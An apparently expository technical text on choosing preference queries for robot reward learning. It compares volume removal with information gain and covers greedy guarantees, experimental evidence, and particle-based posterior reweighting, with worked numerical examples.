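The software has to choose the query before it knows the answer. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work at greater length, scores a two-option query by its worst case:

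$$V_{\min}(Q)=\min\{1-\bar P(A),\,1-\bar P(B)\}=\min\{\bar P(A),\,\bar P(B)\}.$$

The two forms are equal because the average probabilities sum to one. For the query $\psi=(2,-2)$ and samples a to d, $\bar P(A)=0.396$. Answer A would remove 0.604 of the volume and answer B 0.396, so the query's score is the smaller value, 0.396.

For $K$ options, Bıyık and colleagues use the expected volume instead. Answer $q$ arrives with probability $\bar P(q)$ and removes $1-\bar P(q)$, which gives

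$$V(Q)=\sum_{q}\bar P(q)\,\bigl(1-\bar P(q)\bigr)=1-\sum_q\bar P(q)^2\approx1-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{q}\Bigl(\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,w_m)\Bigr)^2.$$

The example query scores 0.478 on this scale. With two options, the expected volume is $2\bar P(A)\bar P(B)$, which increases with the smaller probability, so both scores rank queries identically. With three options, the rankings can differ. For example, average probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) score higher than (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) in the worst case, 0.5 to 0.45, but lower on expected volume, 0.5 to 0.596.

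Either score needs the reward of each option under each sample, which takes $MKd$ multiplications and $MK$ exponentials per query. Bıyık and Sadigh search a fixed pool of candidates, so their cost grows linearly with the size of the pool. Sadigh and colleagues instead synthesised queries by continuous optimisation, which is possible because the sampled score has a gradient. Writing $s_m$ for $P(A\mid Q,w_m)$,

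$$\nabla_\psi\bar P(A)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m(1-s_m)\,w_m.$$

The chain rule carries this gradient back through the features and the car's dynamics to the starting state and the steering and acceleration commands. For the example query, the gradient is (0.063, 0.086), so drive A should keep more speed and give up less room. A long step in that direction reaches about $\psi=(2.6,-1.2)$, where the worst-case score is 0.497. The query is useful there because the four samples' probabilities for A differ widely, at 0.90, 0.70, 0.31 and 0.11.

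### The identical-trajectory theorem

Suppose the software shows the same drive twice. Every weight vector gives each option a probability of one half, so the worst-case score is 0.5, which beats 0.497. The person picks one at random, and the software halves the density everywhere, which leaves the posterior unchanged after renormalising.

Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this happens for any posterior: a query of $K$ identical trajectories is a global optimum of the volume-removal problem. Their proof writes the objective as

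$$1-\mathbb E_w\Bigl[\sum_{q}P(q\mid Q,w)^2\Bigr]\le1-\frac1K.$$

The bound holds because $K$ probabilities that sum to one have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. A query with identical trajectories makes the probabilities equal for every $w$, so it reaches the bound.

However, the proof averages squared probabilities, while the sampled formula in the same paper squares averaged probabilities. The discrepancy comes from the notation $\mathbb E_q\mathbb E_w[1-P(q\mid Q,w)]$, which does not specify whether the answer $q$ comes from the same $w$ that appears inside the brackets. Calculating the volume removed requires drawing the answer from its average probability $\bar P(q)$ and then averaging the loss over all $w$, which squares the averages. The theorem still holds after this correction, since the averages $\bar P(q)$ also sum to one and identical trajectories make each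 of them $1/K$.

The two versions still differ a lot in what else they reward. For two options,

$$2\,\bar P(A)\,\bar P(B)=2\,\mathbb E_w\bigl[P(A\mid w)\,P(B\mid w)\bigr]+2\,\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl[P(A\mid w)\bigr].$$

The expectation on the right measures how much the person would hesitate, and the variance measures how much the samples disagree about the answer. The example query's 0.478 consists of 0.303 from hesitation and 0.175 from disagreement. A query with identical trajectories scores 0.5, all of it from hesitation. True volume removal weights the two terms equally, so it can't distinguish a person's indifference from the robot's uncertainty about what the person prefers. The objective in the proof contains only the hesitation term, and a robot that maximised it would choose queries on which nobody has a preference.

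This affects an example in the same paper. In query $Q_A$, every sample gives both options a probability of one half. In $Q_B$, half of the samples are almost certain of the first option and half are almost certain of the second. Bıyık and colleagues say that volume removal rates the two queries equally. The sampled formula does score both at 0.5, but the formula in their proof scores $Q_A$ at 0.5 and $Q_B$ close to zero, the worst possible value.

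Queries that compare near-identical trajectories are also a problem. In their journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues describe a car learning how fast to merge, with a uniform prior between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, and hardly anyone could tell the difference. This would be the right question for a person who never made mistakes, since the answer would rule out half of the range.

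### Why the method worked anyway

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in practice because its optimisation problem is non-convex. Solvers stop at local optima, which may be more informative than the useless global one.

I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ this is only part of the explanation, because under the sampled formula many informative queries are global optima as well.

Swapping A and B turns $\bar P(A)$ into $1-\bar P(A)$, and $\bar P(A)$ changes continuously with $\psi$, so every circle centred on $\psi=0$ has a point where $\bar P(A)$ is one half. These points form a ridge that runs through $\psi=0$ and extends far beyond it. A solver that starts from two very different drives climbs to a nearby part of the ridge, as the step from (2, −2) to (2.6, −1.2) nearly did, and nothing then moves it along the ridge towards identical drives. The starting point therefore matters at least as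 much as any failure of the solver.

Under a uniform prior, the symmetry between $w$ and $-w$ gives every pair of trajectories a score of exactly 0.5, so the score cannot help choose the first question. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of $\bar P(A)$ for a query like the example has a standard error of about 0.01, and the software ranks the candidates by sampling noise. The noise also favours similar drives, because their predicted probabilities barely vary between samples, which keeps their scores close to the maximum.

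The shortcut likelihood may also have helped. Sadigh's thesis uses the same symbol for the logistic function and for its replacement, $\min(1,\exp(I\,w\cdot\psi))$, so it is unclear which one the program used for scoring. With the replacement, identical trajectories have a likelihood of 1 under every $w$ and remove no volume, while the example query scores 0.200. A program that scored queries with the shortcut would therefore never have preferred identical trajectories, no matter how good its solver was.

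The problem occurs in practice with the logistic score. Bıyık and colleagues report in the APReL paper that volume removal often produces queries with very similar trajectories. Their library also offers a "disagreement" method, which chooses two weight vectors and then uses a planner to find the best trajectory under each.

### The greedy guarantee

Finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so the software is greedy: it picks the best next query and ignores the ones after it. Sadigh proves that this costs little in terms of volume. If the best adaptive strategy removes a volume $\mathrm{OPT}_k$ in $k$ queries, the greedy strategy removes in expectation at least

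$$(1-e^{-l/k})\,\mathrm{OPT}_k$$

in $l$ queries. Thirty greedy queries therefore remove at least 95% of what the best strategy could remove in ten.

The proof rests on adaptive submodularity, which means that a query's expected contribution never grows as answers accumulate. To see why this holds, let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the masses that would survive answers A and B, measured without ever renormalising. Answer A has probability $m_A/(m_A+m_B)$ and removes $m_B$, and the reverse holds for B, so the query is expected to remove

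$$\frac{2\,m_A\,m_B}{m_A+m_B}.$$

Earlier answers can only shrink $m_A$ and $m_B$, and this expression falls when either of them does.

The theorem assumes that the person answers according to the logistic model and that the software updates with the same model. It also ignores errors from sampling the weights and from non-convex optimisation. The thesis's own algorithm breaks the assumption about updating, because it uses the shortcut. Sadigh adds that even a perfect search might make little progress, since the car's dynamics may not allow any good query. (Bıyık and Sadigh extend the guarantee to batches of $b$ queries, at the price of $b$ times as many queries.)

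More seriously, the guarantee concerns the wrong quantity. No two-option query can be expected to remove more than half of the remaining mass, and identical trajectories always remove exactly half. A robot that asked someone to compare a drive with itself ten times would remove 99.9% of the original volume, matching the best possible strategy, but would learn nothing. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the journal paper that little can be inferred from the result about learning performance, because the volume is unnormalised. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) still introduces the method with its submodularity and the resulting guarantees.

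### The driving experiments of 2017

The early evidence for volume removal came from a driving simulator. The two drives in each query started in the same state, with the second car moving the same way, and differed only in what the first car did over five time steps. The reward's five features were distance to the road's edges and versions of the four described earlier. An ideal simulated user, who knew the true weights, compared the drives.

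Sadigh compared the full method with two alternatives. A non-active version picked a random scenario, drew two weight vectors from the current posterior and showed the best drive for each. A non-synthesis version chose queries actively, but from a fixed set of sampled candidates. Sadigh measured success by the average cosine between the sampled and true weight vectors, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every sample points in the true direction.

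The full method beat the non-active version ($t(1999)=122.4$) and the non-synthesis version ($t(1999)=35.4$), both with $p<0.0001$. Dividing these t-values by the square root of 2,000 gives average advantages of 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, so choosing queries actively gave a much more consistent advantage than synthesising them. If the 2,000 pairs include successive queries from the same runs, they are not independent and the p-values are too small. The simulation also used an ideal user, who never gets a close comparison wrong, so it left out one of the main drawbacks of asking hard questions.

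All the methods did better when they could choose feature differences directly, without having to produce real drives. Active choice still helped, but synthesis no longer had an advantage over a fixed set. Sadigh's explanation is that a fixed set covers the five-dimensional space of feature differences well, and that searching it does not get stuck in local optima. Synthesis therefore seems to have an advantage because the space of possible drives is hard to cover, not because of the volume score itself.

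The user study tested whether people could use the method at all and did not compare it with another. Each participant started from the same reference distribution and answered ten queries to update it. Participants then rated drives on a seven-point scale. The drives were optimal for the learned weights, for slightly perturbed weights or for heavily perturbed weights. People preferred the drives from the learned weights, but most participants' weights were very similar, so the study did not show that the method could personalise driving. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limits of the features and the simulator. The shared reference distribution is another plausible cause, since ten two-option answers carry at most ten bits and may not have changed it much.

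## Scoring queries by information gain

A query's volume removal score rises as much with the person's hesitation as with disagreement among the samples. Information gain subtracts the hesitation, so comparing a drive with itself scores zero. Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain in *Asking Easy Questions* as a replacement for volume removal. It uses the same samples and about the same amount of computation.

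### From uncertainty about weights to uncertainty about answers

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an answer $q$ it is

$$H(q)=-\sum_q P(q)\log_2 P(q).$$

The entropy of the answer to a query is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, 0.469 bits when one of them has probability 0.9, and zero when the answer is certain. For the reward weights, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, $H(w)=-\int p(w)\log_2 p(w)\,dw$, where $p(w)$ is the current posterior. The entropy of a uniform distribution falls by one bit each time the volume it covers halves.

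The information gain of a query is the expected fall in the entropy of $w$. Textbooks call it the mutual information between $w$ and the answer:

$$G(Q)=H(w)-\mathbb E_q\bigl[H(w\mid q,Q)\bigr].$$

Samples don't give the information gain directly. The entropy of $w$ depends on the height of the density, which depends on the unknown normalizing constant $Z$, but samples only show where the density is high. The formula also seems to require a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query.

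Bayes' rule removes both problems. The expected fall in entropy is the average of $\log_2[p(w\mid q,Q)/p(w)]$, where $w$ comes from the posterior and $q$ is an answer from a person with those weights. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(w\mid q,Q)}{p(w)}=\frac{P(q\mid Q,w)}{\bar P(q)},$$

with $\bar P(q)$ the average probability of the answer, as before. The density of $w$ has disappeared. Splitting the logarithm of the right-hand side into two terms gives

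$$G(Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb E_w\bigl[H(q\mid Q,w)\bigr].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew $w$ exactly, which comes from the person's hesitation. Both terms depend only on answer probabilities, which the software can calculate for any sample.

For the running query, $\psi=(2,-2)$, the four samples give these values.

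| Sample | $P(A\mid w)$ | Entropy of the answer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.832 | 0.653 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | 0.168 | 0.653 |
| d | 0.083 | 0.413 |
| Average | 0.396 | 0.680 |

An answer with probability 0.396 has entropy 0.968. The average entropy per sample is 0.680, and the difference, before rounding, is 0.289 bits.

The original definition gives the same number. Four equally weighted samples have an entropy of 2 bits. Answer A would change their weights to 0.526, 0.316, 0.106 and 0.053, which have an entropy of 1.580 bits, and answer B would leave an entropy of 1.798 bits. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the answers' probabilities of 0.396 and 0.604, is 1.711 bits, so the expected reduction is 0.289 bits.

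Here is how the two scores rate four queries on the same samples.

| $\psi$ | Volume removed, worst case | Information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical drives | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0.396 | 0.289 |
| (2.6, −1.2) | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| (5.2, −2.4) | 0.498 | 0.634 |

The last two queries point the same way in feature space, but the drives in the last one differ twice as much. Volume removal barely distinguishes them, because both lie on the ridge where the two answers are about equally likely. Information gain roughly doubles, so a solver that uses it has a reason to move along the ridge, away from identical drives. (Whether the car can physically produce drives that far apart is another matter.)

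For two options, information gain is roughly the disagreement term of volume removal, rescaled:

$$G(Q)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl[P(A\mid w)\bigr]}{2\ln 2\;\bar P(A)\,\bar P(B)}.$$

For the running query this gives 0.265, reasonably close to 0.289.

### One table for the whole pool

With $M$ samples, the estimator in *Asking Easy Questions* is

$$G(Q)\approx\frac1M\sum_q\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,w_m)\,\log_2\frac{P(q\mid Q,w_m)}{\bar P(q)},\qquad \bar P(q)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,w_m).$$

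If the samples are particles with importance weights $v_m$ that sum to one, $v_m$ replaces $1/M$ in both places. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) uses this weighting in ecology, where the particle values and weights are enough to predict an experiment's outcome and score the experiment.

Suppose the person has answered A to the example query, which gives the four samples the shares listed above. Asking the same question again would now have an information gain of 0.210 bits. Calculating this requires no new samples.

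For two-option queries, the software can score the entire pool from one table, with a row for each sample and a column for each candidate query:

```
inputs:
  W     M x d   sampled reward weights
  v     M       importance weights, total 1 (1/M each for plain samples)
  PSI   J x d   feature differences of the J candidate queries

h(p) = -p*log2(p) - (1-p)*log2(1-p),  with h(0) = h(1) = 0

S       = logistic(W * transpose(PSI))    # M x J table of P(A | w)
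p_mean  = v * S                           # J predicted probabilities of A
robot   = h(p_mean)                       # uncertainty about the answer
person  = v * h(S)                        # average hesitation
gain    = robot - person
return the query with the largest gain
```

With 1,000 samples and 500,000 queries, the table takes 2 gigabytes in single precision, so a program would normally work through the pool in blocks. The entries must be logistic probabilities because the values of the sampler's shortcut likelihood don't sum to one over the two answers.

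The "About Equal" button adds a third answer to the sum. With $\delta=1$, the information gain of the running example query rises from 0.289 to 0.353 bits. Identical trajectories still score zero because the three answer probabilities are the same under every sample.

Papers from 2026 still use this estimator. Merker and colleagues apply it to a seven-jointed arm and include their per-feature multipliers in the answer probabilities. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also scores queries by information gain, but its samples are neural-network reward models.

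### Why one set of samples is enough

Elsewhere in experimental design, information gain has a reputation for requiring a lot of computation. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that an ordinary average over samples can't estimate it. If the outcome is a sensor reading, there are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the program has to simulate some of them and, for each one, take a second average over parameters to estimate its probability.

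The inner average slows convergence. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that with $T$ evaluations in total, the mean squared error of such an estimator shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$ at best, compared with $T^{-1}$ for an ordinary average. With a million evaluations and similar constants, the nested estimator's mean squared error is about a hundred times larger.

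A preference query has only two or three possible answers, so the program can list them all instead of simulating them. The samples used to compute $\bar P(q)$ also give the average entropy of the answer given the reward. Rainforth and colleagues derive an estimator of the same form for any experiment with finitely many outcomes and prove that it converges at the standard Monte Carlo rate.

Using one set of samples biases the estimated gain slightly downward. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average over a few samples is, on average, below the true value, while the hesitation term has no such bias. To second order, the shortfall is about $G(Q)/M$, or 1% of the gain with 100 independent samples. With a single sample, the two terms are equal and every query scores zero. Particles that have collapsed onto one point produce the same false zero.

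When the possible answers are listed, this bias hardly changes the ranking of queries, because all gains shrink by nearly the same proportion. For engineering experiments with simulated outcomes, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* that reusing samples typically biases the gain downwards and shrinks the differences between designs, so they leave each sample out of its own inner average. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011), however, reports biases of the same order with and without reuse.

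Random error is the bigger concern with small $M$. Suppose the posterior put equal probability on a, b, c and d, and the software drew 100 independent samples from it. The estimated gain of the running query would have a standard error of about 0.021 bits. The query (2.6, −1.2) is better than the running query by only 0.032 bits. If the software used separate samples for the two queries, the estimated difference would have a standard error of 0.029 bits, and the software would pick the worse query about one time in seven.

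Scoring both queries on the same samples reduces that standard error to 0.009 and makes the wrong choice very rare. If too many of the samples favor speed, both scores rise or fall together, and much of the error cancels when they are compared. Dinkel and colleagues share samples between designs for this reason. The table automatically uses the same samples for both queries.

They also estimate how reliably the winner is identified. In our setting, this means drawing rows of the table at random with replacement, rescoring the leading queries, and counting how often the same one wins. If the winner keeps changing, the software can draw more samples and rescore only the leaders. This is probably more care than choosing a query requires, since confusing two nearly equal queries does little harm. However, the highest of 500,000 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, which matters if the software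 uses it to decide whether to ask another query.

### Questions that a person can answer

The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit for both $Q_A$, which is a tie under every sample, and $Q_B$, which splits the samples into two confident halves. The person's hesitation is 1 bit for $Q_A$ and nearly zero for $Q_B$, so the information gain is 0 for $Q_A$ and nearly 1 bit for $Q_B$.

Among queries whose answers are equally unpredictable, maximizing information gain selects the one that people would answer most confidently, whatever their preferences turn out to be. The score therefore needs no separate term for how easy a query is to answer. For example, a passenger would be asked to choose between clearly different merging speeds rather than between 24.9 and 25.1 mph.

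This holds mainly at the beginning. Once the posterior is narrow, the samples agree about every easy question, and the gain is approximately

$$G(Q)\approx\frac{\bar P(A)\,\bar P(B)}{2\ln 2}\,\mathrm{Var}_w[w\cdot\psi].$$

For a given spread in the reward gap, information gain is largest when the two answers are equally likely. Such a question gives about five times as much information as one the person would answer the same way 95% of the time. Late in learning, scoring by information gain therefore favors close comparisons again, as long as the size of the gap still varies across the samples.

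*Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that near convergence the options in a query have rewards close to zero, so the person teaching the robot sees no sign that its estimate is still improving. In their journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues cite related research that found easy questions can leave people thinking the robot doesn't understand something it has already learned.

"Easy" also means easy according to the answer model. A choice between a much faster drive and a much roomier one has a large reward gap for sample a, so it counts as easy for that person under the model, but real people may agonise over such a trade-off. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person.

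### The 2019 experiments

*Asking Easy Questions* provided the evidence that made information gain the standard choice, using four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, the driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people, with true weight vectors drawn at random from the surface of the unit ball. The software searched a fixed pool of 500,000 random queries. They measured success by alignment, the same average cosine as in the 2017 experiments, with $M=100$ samples.

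Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" button. The button helped volume removal considerably, partly because with $\delta=1$ the three answers to a query comparing identical trajectories have unequal probabilities, so the query no longer gets the maximum volume removal score.

The simulated people also made fewer mistakes, meaning answers that contradicted their true weights. These are the average counts per person.

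| Task | Wrong, information gain | Wrong, volume removal | Wrong with button, information gain | Wrong with button, volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The reduction was largest in the early queries, as expected from the formula for a narrow posterior. The paper reports that information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries, so most of the gap in the table seems to arise because volume removal's queries are unusually hard. Information gain's queries are about as easy to answer as random ones, and far more informative than volume removal's.

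Information gain also did better in a repeat of the experiment that left out the Fetch arm and used continuous optimisation instead of a fixed pool. This addresses the concern that the fixed pool was unfair to volume removal because an exhaustive search finds near-ties that a continuous solver might miss. However, the simulated people still answered according to the software's own model.

The user studies partly address this. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without the button. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

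Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p<0.005$). They reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs in driving ($p<0.05$) and tossing ($p<0.005$). After these two simulations, they compared the best trajectory under each method's learned weights and preferred the one from information gain ($p<0.05$). The Fetch study left out this comparison because optimising the arm's trajectories took too long, so the evidence that real people prefer the resulting robot behaviour comes from 15 participants and two simulators.

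### When to stop asking

Information gain $G(Q)$ is measured in bits, so the software can compare it with the cost of asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer, and choose the query with the largest $G(Q)-c(Q)$. If this difference is negative for every query, the robot stops asking.

To test the rule they used a cost that favours queries in which one feature differs much more than the others:

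$$c(Q)=\epsilon-|\psi_{i}|+\max_{j\neq i}|\psi_j|,$$

where $i$ is the feature with the largest difference. The running query costs $\epsilon$, since its two differences are equally large, and (2.6, −1.2) costs $\epsilon-1.4$. They set $\epsilon$ using 100 simulated people, so that the robot would stop about when alignment levelled off, and then tested it on 100 others. The total of gain minus cost came out near its optimum in all four tasks. A designer with real users has no true weights from which to measure alignment, so choosing $\epsilon$ would involve more guesswork.

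The 2019 paper also says that stopping is optimal if and only if the best value is negative. This claim is too strong because the proof bounds the total gain only for a list of further queries fixed in advance, whereas a robot can decide whether to continue after each answer.

Suppose two candidate weight vectors remain, one with 95% of the probability, and the only available query is one on which they predict opposite answers with 90% confidence. The gain is 0.115 bits. If asking costs 0.12 bits, the rule stops. But there is a 14% chance of the answer that the leading candidate makes improbable. The probabilities would then be 68% and 32%, and repeating the question would be worth 0.471 bits. A robot that asks once, and again only after this surprise, comes out ahead on average:

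$$0.115-0.12+0.14\times(0.471-0.12)=0.044\text{ bits}.$$

The rule therefore errs towards stopping too early. (The overestimated top score from a small sample pushes the other way.)

The same example shows why greedy selection has no guarantee here. The query's expected contribution quadruples after one answer, which violates adaptive submodularity. The 2019 paper used ordinary submodularity to claim a guarantee like the one for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew that claim in the journal version, noting that information gain is submodular but not adaptively submodular.

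### Ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour

Information gain counts every bit about $w$ equally. But a query that distinguishes (0.3, 0.3) from (0.6, 0.6) only reveals how consistently the person answers, because the two vectors have the same direction. Similarly, a bit about the weight on a feature that almost never varies on the road counts as much as a bit about the weight on a feature that matters in every drive.

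Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences between weight vectors matter by supplying a function $f(w,w')$ that is high when two vectors lead to similar behaviour. The software then picks the query that maximises the expected value of $f$ for two independent draws from the updated posterior.

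This seems to require new samples for every possible answer, but the existing ones suffice. After answer $q$, sample $w_m$ carries a share of the posterior proportional to $P(q\mid Q,w_m)$. The expected similarity is therefore

$$\sum_q\frac{1}{\bar P(q)}\,\frac1{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{m'=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,w_m)\,P(q\mid Q,w_{m'})\,f(w_m,w_{m'}).$$

The answer probabilities come from the same table as before. The software computes the $M^2$ values of $f$ once and reuses them for every query. Each query now takes on the order of $M^2$ multiplications instead of $M$, which is practical with 100 samples but slow with 1,000.

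Suppose that on the roads where the car will drive, samples a and b lead to one driving style and c and d to another. Let $f$ be 1 for two vectors with the same style and 0 otherwise. Before any query, two random draws share a style with probability 0.5. After the running query, that probability would be 0.733 if the answer is A and 0.600 if it is B, for an expected value of 0.653. A query that only separated a from b would have a positive information gain but would leave the probability at 0.5.

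Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the updated posterior density. They test three alternatives, each of which compares two reward functions: how well one predicts the choices the other implies, how similarly they rank a set of trajectories, and EPIC, an existing distance that is unaffected by reward changes that leave the best behaviour the same.

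In all their experiments, a reward is learned in one domain and used in another. The queries were answered by simulated people, whose answers agreed with their true reward about 95% of the time. In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second domain. In a simulated feeding task, the robot used queries about one model of arm to learn where to hold the spoon, then applied this to another model. A third task transferred a measure of writing quality from a veterinary forum to a philosophy forum. In each task, the alternatives tested beat information gain, by up to 85%.

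These comparisons give the new method an advantage because its $f$ can use trajectories from the second domain, while information gain uses nothing from that domain. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of a better score from the benefit of knowing where the robot will work. The choice of $f$ isn't obvious either. In the writing task, the version based on predicted choices eventually beat the version based on rankings, even when rankings were the measure of success.

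## Reweighting the samples after each answer

Running a new Metropolis chain after every answer discards a thousand reward weight vectors, most of which are still plausible. The software can instead keep the vectors as particles, each with an importance weight, and use each answer to raise the importance weights of the particles that made that answer likely. This update takes very little computation. But the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the information in the answers, so a fixed set becomes too small sooner when the questions are more informative.

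### The reweighting rule

Let $p_0$ be the distribution that the samples came from, such as the prior, and let $p_n$ be the posterior after $n$ further answers. Write $L_n(w)$ for the product of the probabilities that $w$ gives to those answers. By Bayes' rule $p_n$ is proportional to $p_0L_n$, so the posterior average of any function $f$ is a ratio of two averages over $p_0$:

$$\mathbb E_{p_n}[f]=\frac{\mathbb E_{p_0}[f(w)\,L_n(w)]}{\mathbb E_{p_0}[L_n(w)]}\approx\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m f(w_m),\qquad v_m=\frac{L_n(w_m)}{\sum_{j}L_n(w_j)}.$$

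Both averages converge to their true values as $M$ grows, so their ratio does too, and in that limit the method is exact. (The particles also helped to choose the queries, so the two are not independent. This does no harm in the limit, because the logistic function is smooth enough for the averages to converge for all possible queries at once.)

Since $L_n$ gains one factor per answer, the software can update the importance weights one answer at a time:

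$$v_m\;\leftarrow\;\frac{v_m\,P(q\mid Q,w_m)}{\sum_{j}v_j\,P(q\mid Q,w_j)}.$$

The update uses only the newest answer, because $v_m$ already accounts for the earlier ones. The software can read the probabilities from the table it used to score the queries, in the column for the query it asked. The denominator is the predicted probability $\bar P(q)$ of the answer. Reweighting a thousand particles therefore takes about a thousand multiplications, regardless of how many answers came before, whereas running a new chain after 150 answers requires computing nine million logistic terms.

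Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) use the same rule in *Causal Preference Elicitation* to learn causal graphs from an expert's answers. They note that the starting particles can come from any sampler, so a robot could also start from the output of a Metropolis chain.

As in the Metropolis sampler, adding logarithms is safer than multiplying, because an importance weight that has been rounded to zero stays at zero whatever the later answers are. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (2026), in which a robot uses particles to estimate a person's arm impairment, adds the log-likelihoods to the logarithms of the previous weights.

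### The running example

The four samples a to d start with equal weight. For the query $\psi=(2,-2)$, their probabilities for answer A are 0.832, 0.5, 0.168 and 0.083, respectively.

| Answers so far | a | b | c | d | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 4 |
| A | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 2.56 |
| A, A | 0.708 | 0.256 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 1.76 |
| A, B | 0.231 | 0.413 | 0.231 | 0.126 | 3.42 |

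The last column is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_m v_m^2},$$

which is $M$ when all particles count equally and 1 when one of them has all the weight. It is roughly the number of independent posterior draws that would give equally accurate averages. It can rise as well as fall: when the person contradicts the first answer, b, which had no preference, gains on the others and the weights even out.

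After one answer to equally weighted particles, a little algebra gives

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{M}{1+\mathrm{Var}_w[P(q\mid Q,w)]\,/\,\bar P(q)^2}.$$

The variance in the denominator measures disagreement among the samples, which information gain also favors. The most informative queries therefore tend to reduce the ESS the most. Surprising answers also reduce it more than likely answers do. Answer A, which had a predicted probability of 0.396, lowers the ESS to 2.56, whereas answer B would have left it at 3.23.

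### Degeneracy

If the person never made mistakes, each well-chosen question would halve the set of particles, as in rejection sampling, and a thousand particles would shrink to one after ten answers. Real answers reduce importance weights without setting them to zero, but a few particles still eventually hold nearly all the weight, a state called degeneracy. This happens because the logarithm of a particle's unnormalised weight is a sum with one term per answer. The gap in log weight between the best particle and a typical one therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers, and the ratio of their weights grows exponentially.

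Particle filters are a standard tool in robot localisation, where the same problem is milder because the particles keep spreading into new positions. Between measurements, the filter moves each particle by the robot's commanded motion plus some random error. Filters that track people's intentions sometimes have a similar step. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), on robots that help a person towards a goal they haven't stated, includes a model of how the goal changes over time.

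Reward weights are supposed to stay fixed, so there is no motion to simulate, but the designer could still add small random steps. *HINT-Blimp* (2026), which infers what a person wants from a robotic blimp, treats the intent as static between interactions, and its motion model reduces to a near-static random walk. Using such a model for reward weights would mean assuming that the person's preferences drift. A random step of 0.05 per answer along each axis adds up to a spread of 0.22 over 20 answers, more than half of the prior's 0.41 with four features, so the early answers would gradually lose their influence on the estimate.

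### How many particles the answers use up

The number of particles that reweighting needs depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the starting distribution, which is the average of $\log[p_n(w)/p_0(w)]$ over vectors $w$ from the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log ratio doesn't vary too much around its average. If the divergence is measured in bits, the number is about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$. One of their theorems covers normalised weights, which are used here.

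The divergence is easy to predict, because on average it equals the information gain added up over all the queries so far. To see this, split the log ratio into one term per answer:

$$\log_2\frac{p_n(w)}{p_0(w)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p_i(w)}{p_{i-1}(w)}.$$

Now average over people whose weights come from $p_0$ and who answer according to the model. Given the answers so far, such a person's $w$ follows the current posterior. The left side therefore averages to the expected KL divergence, and each term on the right averages to the expected information gain of its query:

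$$\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\Vert\,p_0)\bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(Q_i)\Bigr].$$

The identity holds even though the robot chose each query based on earlier answers. Bonilla and colleagues prove it for a single answer, and the running example is consistent with it. Answer A moves the importance weights 0.420 bits from their old values, and answer B moves them 0.202 bits. The average of these distances, weighted by the answers' predicted probabilities, is the same 0.289 bits as before.

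A set of $M$ particles drawn from the prior is enough for about $\log_2M$ bits of information, so doubling the set adds one bit. If each answer gives 0.7 bits, which requires a decisive person and clearly different trajectories, a thousand particles are enough for ten bits, or 14 answers. Twenty such answers give 14 bits and require about $2^{14}$, or 16,000, particles. If every query were only as informative as the running example, 20 answers would give 5.8 bits and require 55 particles. More informative questions exhaust the particles in fewer answers, but the robot has learned the same amount by then. The count of bits restarts whenever the software draws fresh samples from the current posterior.

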